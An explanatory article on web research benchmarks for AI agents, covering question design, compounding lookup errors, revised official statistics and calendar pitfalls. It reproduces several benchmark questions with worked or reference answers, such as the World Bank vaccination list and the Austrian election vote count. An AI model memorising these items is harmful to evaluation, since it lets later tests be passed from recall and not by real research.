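# Benchmarks that test whether AI agents can find and combine statistics and dates from the web

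## What these benchmarks ask an agent to do

A web research benchmark is a set of questions with known answers that researchers use to measure how well an AI system finds and combines facts from the web. In one family of these benchmarks, each answer is a number, a date, or a list or table of such facts, and the system has to work it out from public sources such as statistical releases, company filings, election returns or historical records. Universities, AI companies and research firms have published many of these tests since 2023, partly because people already give this kind of work to AI systems and because a number is much easier to mark than an essay.

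### One question, worked through

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), a set of 900 questions from researchers at Google, includes a request from a user who needs small countries for a case study on vaccination. The user wants every country with a population between 1 and 2 million, a life expectancy of at least 75 years, and a measles vaccination rate of at least 85% among young children. All the data must be the World Bank's for 2023. The agent should leave out countries with no immunization figure for that year and reply with only a comma-separated list.

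The World Bank publishes total population, life expectancy at birth, and measles immunization among children aged 12 to 23 months as separate indicators, each a table with a row per country and a column per year. So a sensible solver searches for each indicator, downloads the three tables, keeps the 2023 column of each, and joins them by country. The solver also has to delete the rows for groupings like the euro area.

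Population is the best filter to apply first because it removes the most rows. About a dozen countries had between 1 and 2 million people in 2023: Bahrain, Cyprus, Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Estonia, Eswatini, Kosovo, Latvia, Mauritius, North Macedonia, Timor-Leste, and Trinidad and Tobago. Life expectancy then rules out Djibouti, Equatorial Guinea, Eswatini and Timor-Leste by a wide margin. It probably also rules out Mauritius and Trinidad and Tobago, but they are close enough to 75 that a solver should check the exact figures instead of rounded ones. Kosovo is probably the reason for the user's rule about missing data, because it is not a member of the World Health Organization (WHO), whose estimates are used in the measles table.

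That leaves five countries for the measles filter. The four European figures below come from *Immunization against measles*, a page on Knoema, which republishes official statistics. The figure for Bahrain is older and comes from *Immunization, measles (% of children ages 12-23 months)* on IndexMundi, a similar site.

| Country | Population, 2023 (millions, rounded) | Life expectancy of 75 or more | Measles immunization, 2023 (%) | On the list |
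|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | 1.6 | yes | 99 (2020 or earlier) | yes |
| Cyprus | 1.3 | yes | 82 | no |
| Estonia | 1.4 | yes | 89 | yes |
| Latvia | 1.9 | yes | 96 | yes |
| North Macedonia | 1.8 | yes | 73 | no |

The list is therefore Bahrain, Estonia and Latvia. This is a solver's answer, not the reference answer that the benchmark's makers treat as correct, and it assumes that Bahrain's coverage did not fall by 15 points in a few years.

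Estonia's place in the answer is less certain than the table suggests, because it depends on which release of the data the agent uses and whether the threshold includes 85% itself. The measles indicator comes from WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, which revise figures for past years. WHO and UNICEF's *Estonia* (2026) changes the 2023 figure from 89% to 85%. The new figure is an interpolation. Estonia reported 84%, but the agencies set the report aside because vaccinators had not sent all their records to a new electronic system. An agent that finds 85% should still list Estonia, since the user wrote "at least 85%". But Gupta and colleagues write the filter as ">85%" in their outline of the steps, which would exclude Estonia.

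### The agent, the harness and the open part of the question

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as web search, a page reader and code, until it gives an answer. The harness is the software around the model that supplies the tools, the instructions and the limits on steps or time. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, call it a scaffolding program. In the cycle they describe, the model reads the task, optionally writes some reasoning about what to do next, and then writes an action. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the record and gives the whole record back to the model, which picks another action.

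Harnesses differ a good deal in what they let agents do. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) gave its agents a Google search tool, a tool for querying documents, and a budget of 50 actions per task, which they rarely used up. The earlier *Towards a Realistic Long-Term Benchmark for Open-Web Research Agents* (Mühlbacher, Bosse and Phillips, 2024) also supplied a Python session for calculations, but its agents could not look at a chart or click a button to show more of a page. Scores therefore depend on the harness as well as the model. On the World Bank question, an agent with Python can join three tables of some two hundred rows in a few lines, while an agent without it has to pick out the countries by reading. An agent that cannot operate a web page may never get the full table.

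The World Bank question is open-ended in that the user doesn't tell the agent how to find the answer. The agent can start with life expectancy instead of population. It can download whole tables, or draw up a shortlist from an almanac and then check a dozen countries one at a time. Gupta and colleagues grade only the final set of countries, and only one set is correct for a stated source and year.

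Naming the World Bank as the source also leaves the agent with fewer decisions to make. Many questions in these benchmarks name no publisher, so the agent must decide which of several plausible sources to believe, whether two figures that disagree measure the same thing, and when to stop searching.

### Five forms of answer

In the simplest tasks, an agent has to find a number that is already published on a web page. One example from Bosse and colleagues is the total number of Class II medical device recalls by the FDA, the US regulator of food and drugs. These tasks are difficult because the web is full of similar but incorrect figures, and the troublesome ones are credible but out of date or based on a slightly different definition.

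A derived number doesn't appear on any page, so the agent has to calculate it from numbers that do. This is hard because errors compound. If an agent gets each lookup right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets five in a row right only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A good agent therefore looks for a formula with few terms. Bosse and colleagues make the same point about compounding errors, although their text raises the failure rate to the power of the number of terms. They must mean the success rate, because raising the failure rate to that power would make long calculations more reliable than short ones.

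Questions about dates form a separate class because dates have their own conventions. The answer may be a single date, such as the first year in which any member of a group of artists received a commemorative plaque. It may also be the interval between two dates, in which case the agent has to get both dates right and count the way the question's author intended. March 1 to March 10 is ten days if the first day counts and nine if it doesn't, so careful question writers specify which they mean.

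The World Bank question requires a filtered list, which means the agent starts from a large set and keeps the members that meet every condition. Its three conditions are all thresholds, so the agent can apply them in any order and get the same countries. Order matters when a question involves rankings. In another *DeepSearchQA* question, someone moving house wants cities with an average property price under £200,000, then the five English ones with the most green space, then the three of those with the highest employment. An agent that ranks by employment before green space can end up with different cities. Lists also differ in whether the agent can know it has finished. It can check every row of the World Bank's tables, but nobody publishes a complete register of satellites damaged by accidental collisions in space, which is one of the lists that Bosse and colleagues request. For that list,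 the agent has to judge whether there are more satellites to find.

The largest answers are tables, in which the agent fills in several facts about each of several items and a grader can check each cell separately. One table in *Deep Research Bench* covers software developer jobs in the United States from 2019 to 2023, with columns for the year, the number of jobs, the source, its web address and the percentage change. The work is often more tedious than difficult, which is the premise of *WideSearch*, a benchmark of 200 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, in which agents gather large numbers of small facts and arrange them in a set format.

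Some questions fit more than one form. For example, the answer to one question is the years from 2020 to 2023 in which Nvidia's share price rose by more than 125% and US output rose by more than 2.5%, but the agent finds them by calculating growth rates and then filtering.

### Tests of memory and tests of reports

Two older kinds of test look similar but measure something else. One measures whether a model can answer from what it learned in training, without searching. SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, consists of items like who received a certain engineering award in 2010, which a model can answer reliably only if it remembers the name.

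Newer models may remember facts that older models had to search for. A model trained in 2022 could not have known a population figure for 2023, but one trained in 2026 may. Bosse and colleagues therefore also gave the models each task in a single prompt without tools, as a control, to see whether a model could "remember or hallucinate its way" to the answer. Without this control, a high score might be weak evidence that a model can do research on the web.

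The other kind of test grades a written report. Suppose the user with the vaccination study had asked for a two-page memo on which small countries would suit it. A grader would then have to decide whether the countries were well chosen, whether the claims about them were true, and what the memo had left out. Measures for long answers exist, such as FActScore and LongFact, but Gupta and colleagues point out that they often need expensive human checking or a second language model as judge. With a fixed list, the grader compares three names with the reference answer. However, an agent that reaches the right three names by luck gets full marks, and the score doesn't show whether it could have explained why those countries make a good study.

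### A short history

In an early example from 2023, Kinniment and colleagues at METR (formerly ARC Evals) tested whether agents could acquire resources and copy themselves without human help. One of their 12 tasks was to find the number of valid votes in Austria's 2022 presidential election. Others involved a phishing attack and a Bitcoin wallet. Under the marking rules in the *Find information on Wikipedia Task Spec*, an agent completed the election task if it found 4,056,729 on Wikipedia, and partly completed it if it found the same number elsewhere. The rules limited the task to models whose training data ended before the election, so that none could answer from memory. The four agents ran on versions of GPT-4 and Claude, and two of them completed the task. One of the others did not scroll down far enough and decided to wait for the election results to come out.

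GAIA, also from 2023, was a full benchmark with three levels of difficulty and tasks that mixed browsing, reasoning and reading images. Bosse and colleagues report that people could solve around 90% of even the hardest tasks in about 20 minutes. They thought many of the tasks were contrived because GAIA's makers needed answers that crowdworkers could derive with confidence.

FutureSearch, a start-up that sells AI-assisted research and forecasts, based its benchmark tasks on the kind of work its clients requested. In September 2024, Mühlbacher and colleagues at the company tested agents on tasks such as listing the Chinese AI laboratories that had trained a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Half the score was for the steps of the agent's best strategy and half for the final result, so an agent that found all the necessary information but never combined it scored 0.5. Agents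 running on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since superseded, did clearly better on average than those running on GPT-4o.

Many more such tests appeared in 2025 and 2026. OpenAI released BrowseComp, whose answers are short and hard to find, and FutureSearch followed its first tasks with *Deep Research Bench*. *WideSearch* and *DeepSearchQA* then required broader answers. In May 2026, *PolitNuggets* (Zhu, 2026) had agents assemble the biographies of 400 political figures from scattered sources in several languages, more than 10,000 facts in all.

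## Writing questions whose answers must be assembled

A web research benchmark needs questions that take effort to answer but are easy to mark. Ideally, they also resemble questions a person would ask, and methods for writing them differ most in how closely their questions do this.

### Starting from the answer

One method, which researchers call inversion, is to pick a fact and write a question that hides it. OpenAI used this method to build BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*, the question writers typically combined several characteristics of the fact, each with many possible matches. Finding the answer therefore takes a lot of searching, but checking it against the clues is quick.

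The writers also had to show that each question was hard. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), o1 and an early version of OpenAI's deep research agent failed to solve it. They checked that the answer didn't appear on the first page of results for five Google searches. They aimed for questions that would take most people more than ten minutes to answer.

In *Characterizing Deep Research*, Java, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) made inversion a repeatable procedure. They start with an existing task in which a reader extracts facts from a long document, such as the measured properties of a material in a physics paper. Then they swap the question and the answer, so the agent is given the properties and must name the material and the paper. Old questions are easy to replace because each new batch of papers supplies facts for new ones.

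The weakness of an inverted question is that its writer knows the answer fits the clues but not whether other answers fit too. Java and colleagues check for other answers by hand, and if they find a second one they either add clues or accept both. For *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a later benchmark in the style of BrowseComp, several language models proposed alternative answers and human verifiers tested each one against the clues. Neither check proves that an answer is unique, because both can miss a second answer.

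Inverted questions can also be artificial, since few people know six odd facts about something without knowing what it is. The method works better for names than for numbers, because a set of clues can identify one town, while many places could have a population of 40,000. A question writer who wants a numerical answer has to add a last step, such as asking for the town's population in a certain census, and identifying the town may still be the hardest part.

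### Taking over finished research

Benchmarks can also use questions that somebody has already paid to have answered. About 40% of the 89 tasks in Deep Research Bench came from FutureSearch's work for clients. These questions are realistic almost by definition, and skilled people have already worked out the answers, but outsiders can't inspect most of them. Bosse and colleagues published eight examples and kept the full set private so that the answers wouldn't end up in training data. The company also uses the tasks to improve its own research tools.

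For another 25% or so, Bosse and colleagues took conclusions from in-depth research published online, such as Epoch AI's data on AI models or analyses by the consultancy Deloitte. They then blocked the source page, so the agent had to redo the work instead of reading the result. This takes little effort, but it only works if the tester controls what the agent can open. They couldn't block pages for commercial products like OpenAI's Deep Research, so they compared those products on the other 66 tasks. Blocking the source page also doesn't stop the agent from reading its main finding in a news story.

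They invented the remaining 35% themselves. They consider these questions representative of real research too, with the possible exception of one about Pokémon.

*LongDA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a withheld source to official statistics. Its 505 questions come from 30 publications about 17 US national surveys, and the researchers checked that the public data could reproduce the published results. The agent gets the raw data files and the survey documentation but not the publications. One question asks what share of adults aged 20 and over had obesity in a national health survey. The agent has to find the right variable in the codebooks and notice that the survey has two sets of weights, which correct for some groups being more likely to take part. The survey measures obesity through a physical examination, so the agent needs the examination weights, and using the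 interview weights would bias the figure. The documentation for a survey averages 263,000 tokens, or very roughly 200,000 words.

Official publications are a good source of questions because a statistical agency thought the numbers worth reporting, and the publication supplies the reference answers. But in *LongDA*, Li and colleagues give agents a folder of files and no web access, so the benchmark tests how well agents work with data that someone else has found. With a search engine, an agent could look up the published report and copy the figure. A web version would have to block 30 publications and everything that quotes them.

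### Starting from the data

Paul, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Deep Information Synthesis*, avoided inversion because they wanted answers that no page states. They asked 16 experts for official data sources and then for hypotheses that the data might support, such as a linear relationship between air quality and deaths from pneumonia across regions of the UK. The experts did the analysis themselves before writing a question. They started with 223 data sources, kept 155 after writing hypotheses and 130 after testing them, and ended with 120 questions. A second person answered every question independently, and Paul and colleagues kept only those for which both answers were identical.

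The resulting tasks are close to what an analyst does, but they are slow to create. Each question took about 5.5 hours, or 660 hours in total for a fairly small benchmark.

An author can also build a question as a chain. For *LakeQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), annotators wrote a small question about one document, then a second question that needs the first answer, and so on through Wikipedia and Data.gov, the US government's open data site. One chain starts with the neighborhoods that border Clinton Hill in Brooklyn, moves to their elementary schools, narrows those to schools with an average class size of at most 10 from 2008 to 2011, and ends with the one that had the fewest violent incidents. The author can easily control the difficulty by adding links, but chained questions tend to become ones that nobody would ask, so *LakeQA*'s reviewers check that the finished question sounds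 natural.

Language models can now do much of this work. Models drafted the questions for *EconWebArena* (2025), which covers official sites such as the Bank of England's. *VADE* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) automated nearly the whole process, producing 1,000 finance questions from 96,524 public files. In one question, a bank's reserve for bad loans has grown by 33% in six months, and the agent has to decide whether this means the loans have become riskier. It doesn't, because total loans grew faster, by 39%.

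In Chen and colleagues' system, one agent first builds an analysis from quoted evidence. A second agent gets the same evidence and tries to reach the same results without seeing the analysis. A third investigates any differences. It also goes back to the evidence when the first two agree, because the agents ran mainly on one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and two of them could make the same mistake. The system writes the question last. Two people with finance backgrounds reviewed 186 of the questions, and 93.5% needed no substantive change.

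### Finding a number and deriving one

Deep Research Bench has eight types of task, including Find Number for published figures and Derive Number for derived ones. One Find Number task is to find the highest reported performance of an AI agent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. The prompt specifies the unit (the average percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt). The agent must give as many decimal places as possible and choose the most reliable figure if it finds several. It must also quote a passage containing the number, or report failure if it can't find one.

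In one Derive Number task, the agent must work out how many months passed between the releases of two language models. The first is Google's PaLM 540B. The second is the earliest model that beat PaLM on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that anyone can now download.

The agent subtracts one date from another, but it also needs PaLM's score and the scores of its rivals, and it has to make sure that no earlier model qualifies. Bosse and colleagues spell out the details that could otherwise produce two answers. The period ends when people could first use the rival model, even if its makers allowed downloads only later. The agent should count calendar months, so December 25, 1998, to June 1, 1999, counts as six, although little more than five months passed.

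### The odds of getting every figure right

If an agent finds each figure with probability *p*, and success on one doesn't affect success on the others, the probability of finding all *k* figures is *p* to the power *k*. For example, an agent with a 90% chance of getting each lookup right has a 59% chance of getting all five right in a question that needs five.

| Chance of finding each figure | 2 figures | 5 figures | 10 figures |
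|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The formula in Bosse and colleagues' text mistakenly uses the failure rate instead of the success rate. With a failure rate of 0.1 and five figures, it gives a one in 100,000 chance of going wrong, but the real chance is 41%.

This is why a formula with few terms helps so much. A question might ask how much the combined population of the five Nordic countries grew over ten years. An agent that looks up each country in both years needs ten figures, and if it gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right 35% of the time. An agent that finds a published Nordic total for both years needs only two figures, and at the same accuracy it gets both right 81% of the time. A published total may include Greenland and the Faroe Islands when the question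 doesn't, but the shorter plan is still more likely to succeed as long as the agent gets each total right more than 59% of the time.

Treating the errors as independent is a strong assumption. If all five figures are in one table, an agent that finds the table will probably get all five, and the chance of success is closer to 0.9 than to 0.59. In the worst case, the errors never coincide and the chance falls to 0.5. The formula also leaves out mistakes in the calculation and the possibility that an agent notices an implausible total and corrects it.

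Wang and colleagues found that accuracy falls sharply as a question requires more documents. Their questions need about 13 on average, and an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time would get 13 steps right only about 25% of the time. The drop is consistent with this calculation but doesn't confirm it, because the individual steps in a long chain may also be harder.

### From a vague question to a sound one

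If a question is unclear, an agent can do everything right and still be marked wrong, for example because official sources often disagree. *NaijaFacts* (2026), a benchmark of facts about Nigeria with an extension to 54 countries, takes each indicator from a single source, partly because the World Bank and national health surveys give different fertility rates.

Unclear formatting instructions can do just as much damage. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?*, Necula (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs to answer 30 questions from the data of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. At first the instructions didn't say how to label the entries in a ranking or how to write the unit. A program that labeled a country "geo" failed because the grader expected "code". When the model could repair its program twice, it got 53.3% of answers exactly right. After Necula added the missing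 instructions and reran the test, the score rose to 76.7%. Marking the original answers more leniently gave 74.4%, so nearly all of the difference was due to labels.

Such problems are common even in careful work. At least 76.7% of the questions that Chen and colleagues kept had needed repairs, most often because the question and the marking scheme didn't match. Some schemes required an item that the question never asked for, or more precision than the sources supported.

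The question "How much has obesity risen in America?" is vague. The table lists the points its author has to settle to turn it into a sound one, partly following the obesity question in *LongDA*.

| Point to settle | What the vague question leaves open | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Place and population | Whether "America" means the United States, and whether children count | US adults aged 20 and over |
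| Definition | What counts as obesity | A measured body mass index of 30 or more, leaving out pregnant women |
| Source | Which survey to use, since people who report their own weight tend to understate it | The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, which weighs them |
| Period | When the rise started and ended | From the 2013–2014 round to the August 2021–August 2023 round |
| Unit | Whether going from 38% to 40% is a rise of 2 percentage points or of about 5% | Percentage points |
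| Rounding | Whether to round before or after subtracting | Round the final answer to one decimal place |
| Cut-off date | Which version of the data to use if the agency revises it | Data released by December 31, 2025 |

The rounding rule can change the answer. If the two rates were 37.76% and 40.34%, the difference would be 2.58 points, which rounds to 2.6. An agent that rounded both rates first would subtract 37.8 from 40.3 and get 2.5.

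The author should also replace "risen" with "changed", because "risen" gives away the direction and might be wrong. And statistical agencies often publish a second version of a rate that adjusts for the age of the population, so the question should rule that out. The finished version is:

> By how many percentage points did the share of US adults with obesity change between the 2013–2014 and August 2021–August 2023 rounds of the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey? Include people aged 20 and over, except pregnant women, and count a measured body mass index of 30 or more as obesity. Do not adjust for age. Use data released by December 31, 2025. Round only the final answer, to one decimal place, and use a minus sign for a fall.

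### Checking whether a model already knows the answer

Even a well-written question needs the control run without tools, to show whether a model can answer it from memory. Bosse and colleagues ran this control and found that tools made almost no difference on tasks where the agent estimates the probability that a claim is true. Models without tools averaged 0.61, and agents on the live web averaged 0.62. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models remembered the topics or were just good at judging what was plausible. On Derive Number tasks, models without tools were effectively unable to produce a correct answer, which makes sense because a derived number may not have appeared anywhere in the training data.

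A question that passes this control may fail it later. BrowseComp checked its questions against GPT-4o without browsing, but in the tests for *LiveBrowseComp* a newer model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5% of BrowseComp questions without tools. This figure is generous, since the model had four tries at each question and needed only one correct answer. If it had the same chance on every question, a success rate of about one in seven per try would produce that result. Still, some of those questions clearly no longer require a search, so testers should repeat the control with each new model. Using several models also helps, because models differ in which facts they can recall without searching. *HyperBrowseComp* (2026) used several for its 423 handwritten questions.

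*LiveBrowseComp* deals with the problem by using new facts. Each of its 335 questions depends on something published in the 90 days before its makers built the benchmark, and verifiers threw out any question they could answer from older pages. Every model scored below 2% without tools. Using new facts is harder with official statistics, because agencies are often most likely to revise their newest figures.

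The control probably understates how much memory helps. A model that cannot answer a question from memory may still remember enough to search in the right places. *LiveBrowseComp* traced agents' searches on a version of BrowseComp and found that more than half of the queries relied on information that had first appeared in the model's reasoning, not in anything it had retrieved.

### What precise wording gives away

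The finished obesity question is fair, but it is much easier than the vague one. Someone who asked the vague question would want the researcher to find a suitable survey, notice that self-reported weights are unreliable and choose a sensible period. The writer of the finished question has already done all of this.

In Necula's study, every question named its dataset, and the model got 27.8% of answers exactly right in a single attempt. When Necula added a card explaining the dataset's codes and units, the score rose to 51.1%, and the number of answers that used the wrong slice of the data fell from 39 out of 90 to 4.

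Paul and colleagues gave models the steps of a solution without the intermediate results. An agent running on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, improved from 3.75 to 10.50 on F1, a score out of 100 that falls when an answer contains wrong items or leaves out right ones. GPT-4.1 without tools improved almost as much, from 3.46 to 9.36, so most of the gain can't have come from better searching. The steps may have helped mainly by showing what to calculate.

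Older tests of turning questions into database queries had the same problem. *PublicAgent* (2025) notes that annotators for Spider, one of the best known, were told to leave out questions that were "vague or too ambiguous". Real users of public data often ask such questions.

A reasonable rule is for a question to specify a detail only when careful researchers could disagree about it. The obesity question should say whether to adjust for age, because both adjusted and unadjusted rates are legitimate. It doesn't need to mention survey weights, because the documentation shows which ones are correct and finding them is part of the task.

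Another partial solution, used by Wang and colleagues, is to describe a source without naming it. One of their datasets has "vadir" in its file name, after New York's system for reporting violence in schools. Their question refers only to violent incidents in New York City public schools, so the agent can't find the file by searching for its name. But the description has to fit only one dataset, and a reviewer has to check that it does.

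Bosse and colleagues, by contrast, usually keep their prompts to a few sentences and don't explain what a thorough answer would involve. They argue that this is how people write to AI systems, and they accept that it makes grading more subjective.

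## Establishing the correct answer from statistics and historical records

Once a question is clear, the benchmark's makers have to settle its reference answer. Looking it up may not be enough, because official sources often publish several values for what seems to be one fact. Statistical offices revise their figures, adjust them for seasonal patterns and change their definitions. Dates cause similar problems because countries have used different calendars and historians can often only estimate when something happened.

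### One month of US jobs, published four times

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers every month and estimates how many jobs they added or cut. Economists call each published version of such an estimate a vintage. The estimate for June 2025 has had four vintages so far.

| Published | Change in jobs, June 2025 | Reason for the new figure |
|---|---|---|
| July 3, 2025 | +147,000 | First estimate |
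| August 1, 2025 | +14,000 | Late reports from employers, new seasonal factors |
| September 5, 2025 | −13,000 | Late reports from employers, new seasonal factors |
| February 11, 2026 | −20,000 | Annual benchmark revision |

The first figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Summary table B. Establishment data, seasonally adjusted* (2025). A month later the Bureau (2025) cut it by 133,000 and called the revision larger than normal. The last two figures come from *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026).

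The early revisions happen partly because many employers answer late. According to slides from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the average collection rate from 2020 to 2023 was 68.3% for the first estimate, 89.0% for the second and 92.8% for the third. BLS also recalculates its seasonal factors, which remove regular patterns such as holiday hiring, and this can change the estimates as much as the late reports do. In an example from the slides, revisions to one year's September and October estimates added 56,000 jobs after seasonal adjustment but only 28,000 before it.

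Each year, the benchmark revision adjusts the survey's job total for March to match a nearly complete count from the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026), the revision lowered the March 2025 total by 0.5%, compared with an average change of 0.2% in either direction over the previous ten years.

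The fourth figure for June 2025 could change again every year until 2030, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reopens about five years of seasonally adjusted data each February. Revisions can also go up. In November 2026, BLS (2026) raised the gain for September from 29,000 jobs to 60,000.

Revisions affect the answers to some questions more than others. The benchmark revision lowered the total number of jobs in June 2025 by 0.6%, from 159.4 million to 158.5 million, so a question about the total would need only a modest tolerance (the distance from the reference answer within which a number still counts as correct). But the monthly change is a small difference between two large totals, and the revision turned it from a clear gain into a small loss. An agent that mixes vintages makes an even larger error. If it subtracts May's new total (158,498,000) from June's old one (159,439,000),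 it gets a gain of 941,000 jobs, which BLS never published.

Each of the four figures is correct if the question specifies its vintage. The question can specify the first estimate, a particular release or a cut-off date. With a cut-off of December 31, 2025, the answer is −13,000. Old vintages are easy to find for this series. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *CES Vintage Data Information* links to tables of every value published since May 2003, and the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive called ALFRED, which the FRED Blog (2025) used to chart the revisions to May and June. If a series has no such archive, the benchmark's makers should save the release themselves.

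### Other reasons official figures disagree

A statistic can have two official values, one seasonally adjusted and one not. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) lowered its count of jobs for March 2025 by 898,000 with seasonal adjustment and by 862,000 without it. The unadjusted figure is 861,000 after accounting for a reconstruction of the data on banks. A news story on the website of the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd reports a preliminary estimate of 911,000 and says that BLS publishes an adjusted figure only with the final revision.

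Secondary sources don't always distinguish adjusted from unadjusted figures. In *March 2026 preliminary benchmark revision for US payrolls -79,000*, Sheehan (2026) compares the new preliminary figure of 79,000, which is unadjusted, with the previous year's adjusted figure of 898,000. The new revision is much smaller either way, but an agent that subtracted one figure from the other would be off by 36,000 jobs.

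A question such as "How many more Americans were working?" can also have two official answers, because surveys count different things. BLS reported 164.5 million employed people in January 2026 from its survey of households and about 158.6 million jobs from its survey of employers. The household survey includes farm workers and the self-employed, while the employer survey counts someone with two payroll jobs twice. From December to January, the household figure rose by 528,000 and the employer figure by 130,000.

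The correct answer depends just as much on definitions. In the same month, 5.8 million people outside the labor force wanted a job, but only 1.7 million of them had looked for one in the past year and could have started work. Of those, 475,000 were "discouraged workers", who believed there were no jobs for them. BLS narrowed the definition of a discouraged worker in 1994, so a question that compares the number of discouraged workers in 1990 and 2026 would rely on two different definitions.

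Some questions about statistics have no answer. BLS, for example, has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because a government shutdown stopped the household survey, so an average for 2025 has to use 11 months. Data files can also change. The Census Bureau replaced the household survey's January 2026 file in March to reflect new population estimates, according to its *CPS Dataset Revision Archive Footnotes* (2026). The original is in an archive, but an agent that downloads the current file may not be able to reproduce the published January figures.

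The values of a price index depend on its base year, the year for which the statistical office sets the index to 100. Suppose an index with a base year of 2015 is 105 in 2020 and 126 in 2025. If the office changes the base year to 2020, the 2025 value becomes 120. Prices rose by 20% from 2020 to 2025 in both versions, but the index rose by 21 points in the first and 20 in the second. A question about percentage growth is therefore safer than one about index points.

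As with the obesity question, the answer depends on when the agent rounds. The published unemployment rate fell by 0.2 points, from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.3% in January 2026. But the fall is 0.3 points if the agent calculates both rates from the numbers of people and rounds only at the end.

### Calendars and uncertain dates

George Washington was born on February 11, 1731, by the Julian calendar, which Britain and its colonies still used, and on February 22, 1732, by the modern Gregorian calendar. The Julian calendar has a leap year every four years and slowly falls behind the seasons. The Gregorian calendar, which several Catholic countries adopted in 1582, leaves out three of those leap years every 400 years. The gap between the calendars was ten days at first and grew to 11 in 1700, 12 in 1800 and 13 in 1900.

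Washington's original birth date, February 11, 1731 (Old Style), becomes February 22, 1732 (New Style) because of two calendar changes Britain made in 1752. England and its colonies had begun the legal year on March 25, so that February came near the end of 1731. Starting the year on January 1 moves it into 1732, and adding 11 days turns February 11 into February 22.

George Washington's Old Style birth date is February 11, 1731. An agent that converts only the year gets February 11, 1732, and one that converts only the day gets February 22, 1731. Using the wrong year can also cause errors in later calculations. Washington died on December 14, 1799, aged 67, but calculating his age from the Old Style date gives 68.

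Converting a date from the Julian to the Gregorian calendar can also change the year. Isaac Newton was born in England on December 25, 1642, which was January 4, 1643, in countries that used the Gregorian calendar. A list of scientists born in 1642 may therefore leave him out, so the question should state the calendar. The interval between events in two countries can also be wrong if their dates come from different calendars. Russia used the Julian calendar until 1918, so its October Revolution took place in November by the Gregorian calendar.

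Other events have several dates because they happened in stages. Delegates signed the US Constitution on September 17, 1787. New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify it on June 21, 1788, which was enough to bring it into effect, and the new government began on March 4, 1789. The question "When did the United States get its constitution?" could refer to any of these dates. A question writer can fix this by naming the stage, such as when the ninth state ratified it.

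Many older events have no known exact date. Reference works give Geoffrey Chaucer's birth as "circa 1340" or "circa 1343", both estimated from the same thin evidence. The Library of Congress' *Extended Date Time Format* explains that the 2004 edition of ISO 8601, the international standard for writing dates, could represent the year 1984 but not "approximately the year 1984". The Library of Congress' *Extended Date/Time Format (EDTF) Specification* (2019) adds notation for several kinds of doubt.

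| Notation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `1984?` | Possibly 1984, but uncertain |
| `1984~` | Approximately 1984 |
| `1984%` | Both uncertain and approximate |
| `156X-12-25` | December 25 in some year of the 1560s |
| `1950S2` | A year from 1900 to 1999, with 1950 as the estimate |
| `[1667,1668,1670..1672]` | One of the years 1667, 1668, 1670, 1671 or 1672 |
| `1985/..` | From 1985, with the end left open |
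| `1985/` | From 1985 to an unknown end |

The notation can also mark individual parts of a date. In `?2004-06-~11`, the year is uncertain, the month is known and the day is approximate.

This format would let a benchmark store what historians know instead of a falsely exact date. But its sign for "approximately" doesn't specify how many years either side are acceptable, so a grader would still need a range. The format also has no marker for the Julian calendar, so Washington's birthday should be entered as `1732-02-22`, with the Old Style date in a separate note. Putting both dates in square brackets would wrongly imply that nobody knows which day is right, when both refer to the same day.

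### Benchmarks built on historical records

*On Path to Multimodal Historical Reasoning* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents HistBench, a set of 414 questions based on manuscripts, images, inscriptions and other sources in 29 languages. Of these, 306 have one exact answer, such as a date, name or place, and 108 are multiple choice. More than 40 contributors, from research assistants to professors, wrote the questions. Contributors had to supply the source material, bibliographic references and an explanation of the answer, so that a reviewer could trace it.

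The questions then went through three reviews. The project team first sent ambiguous and duplicate questions back to their writers for revision. Next, several language models tried each question without the sources, and the team dropped any that more than two models solved. Finally, people with a background in history judged whether the evidence and reasoning were sound. An agent designed for historical work that ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, got 27.5% right on the first attempt, compared with 18.6% for GPT-4o with ordinary web search.

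Removing questions that models can solve makes a benchmark harder, but it also raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. These questions look unsolvable, so the filter nearly always keeps them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong answers and the models solve half of the other 950. The filter leaves 475 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, and the error rate rises from 5% to 9.5%. HistBench rightly places the historians' review after this filter, which gives reviewers a chance to catch the remaining faulty questions.

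Another way to handle thin evidence is to make its strength part of the answer. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HiST-LLM* describes 36,577 multiple-choice questions about whether a characteristic was present, inferred present, inferred absent or absent in a past society. This format reflects the evidence more accurately than a plain yes or no, but a model can be right that a society probably had writing and still fail by misjudging whether the evidence is direct. Qiu and colleagues add that the underlying database relies mostly on English sources, and that the research assistants' backgrounds may have influenced how they defined its variables.

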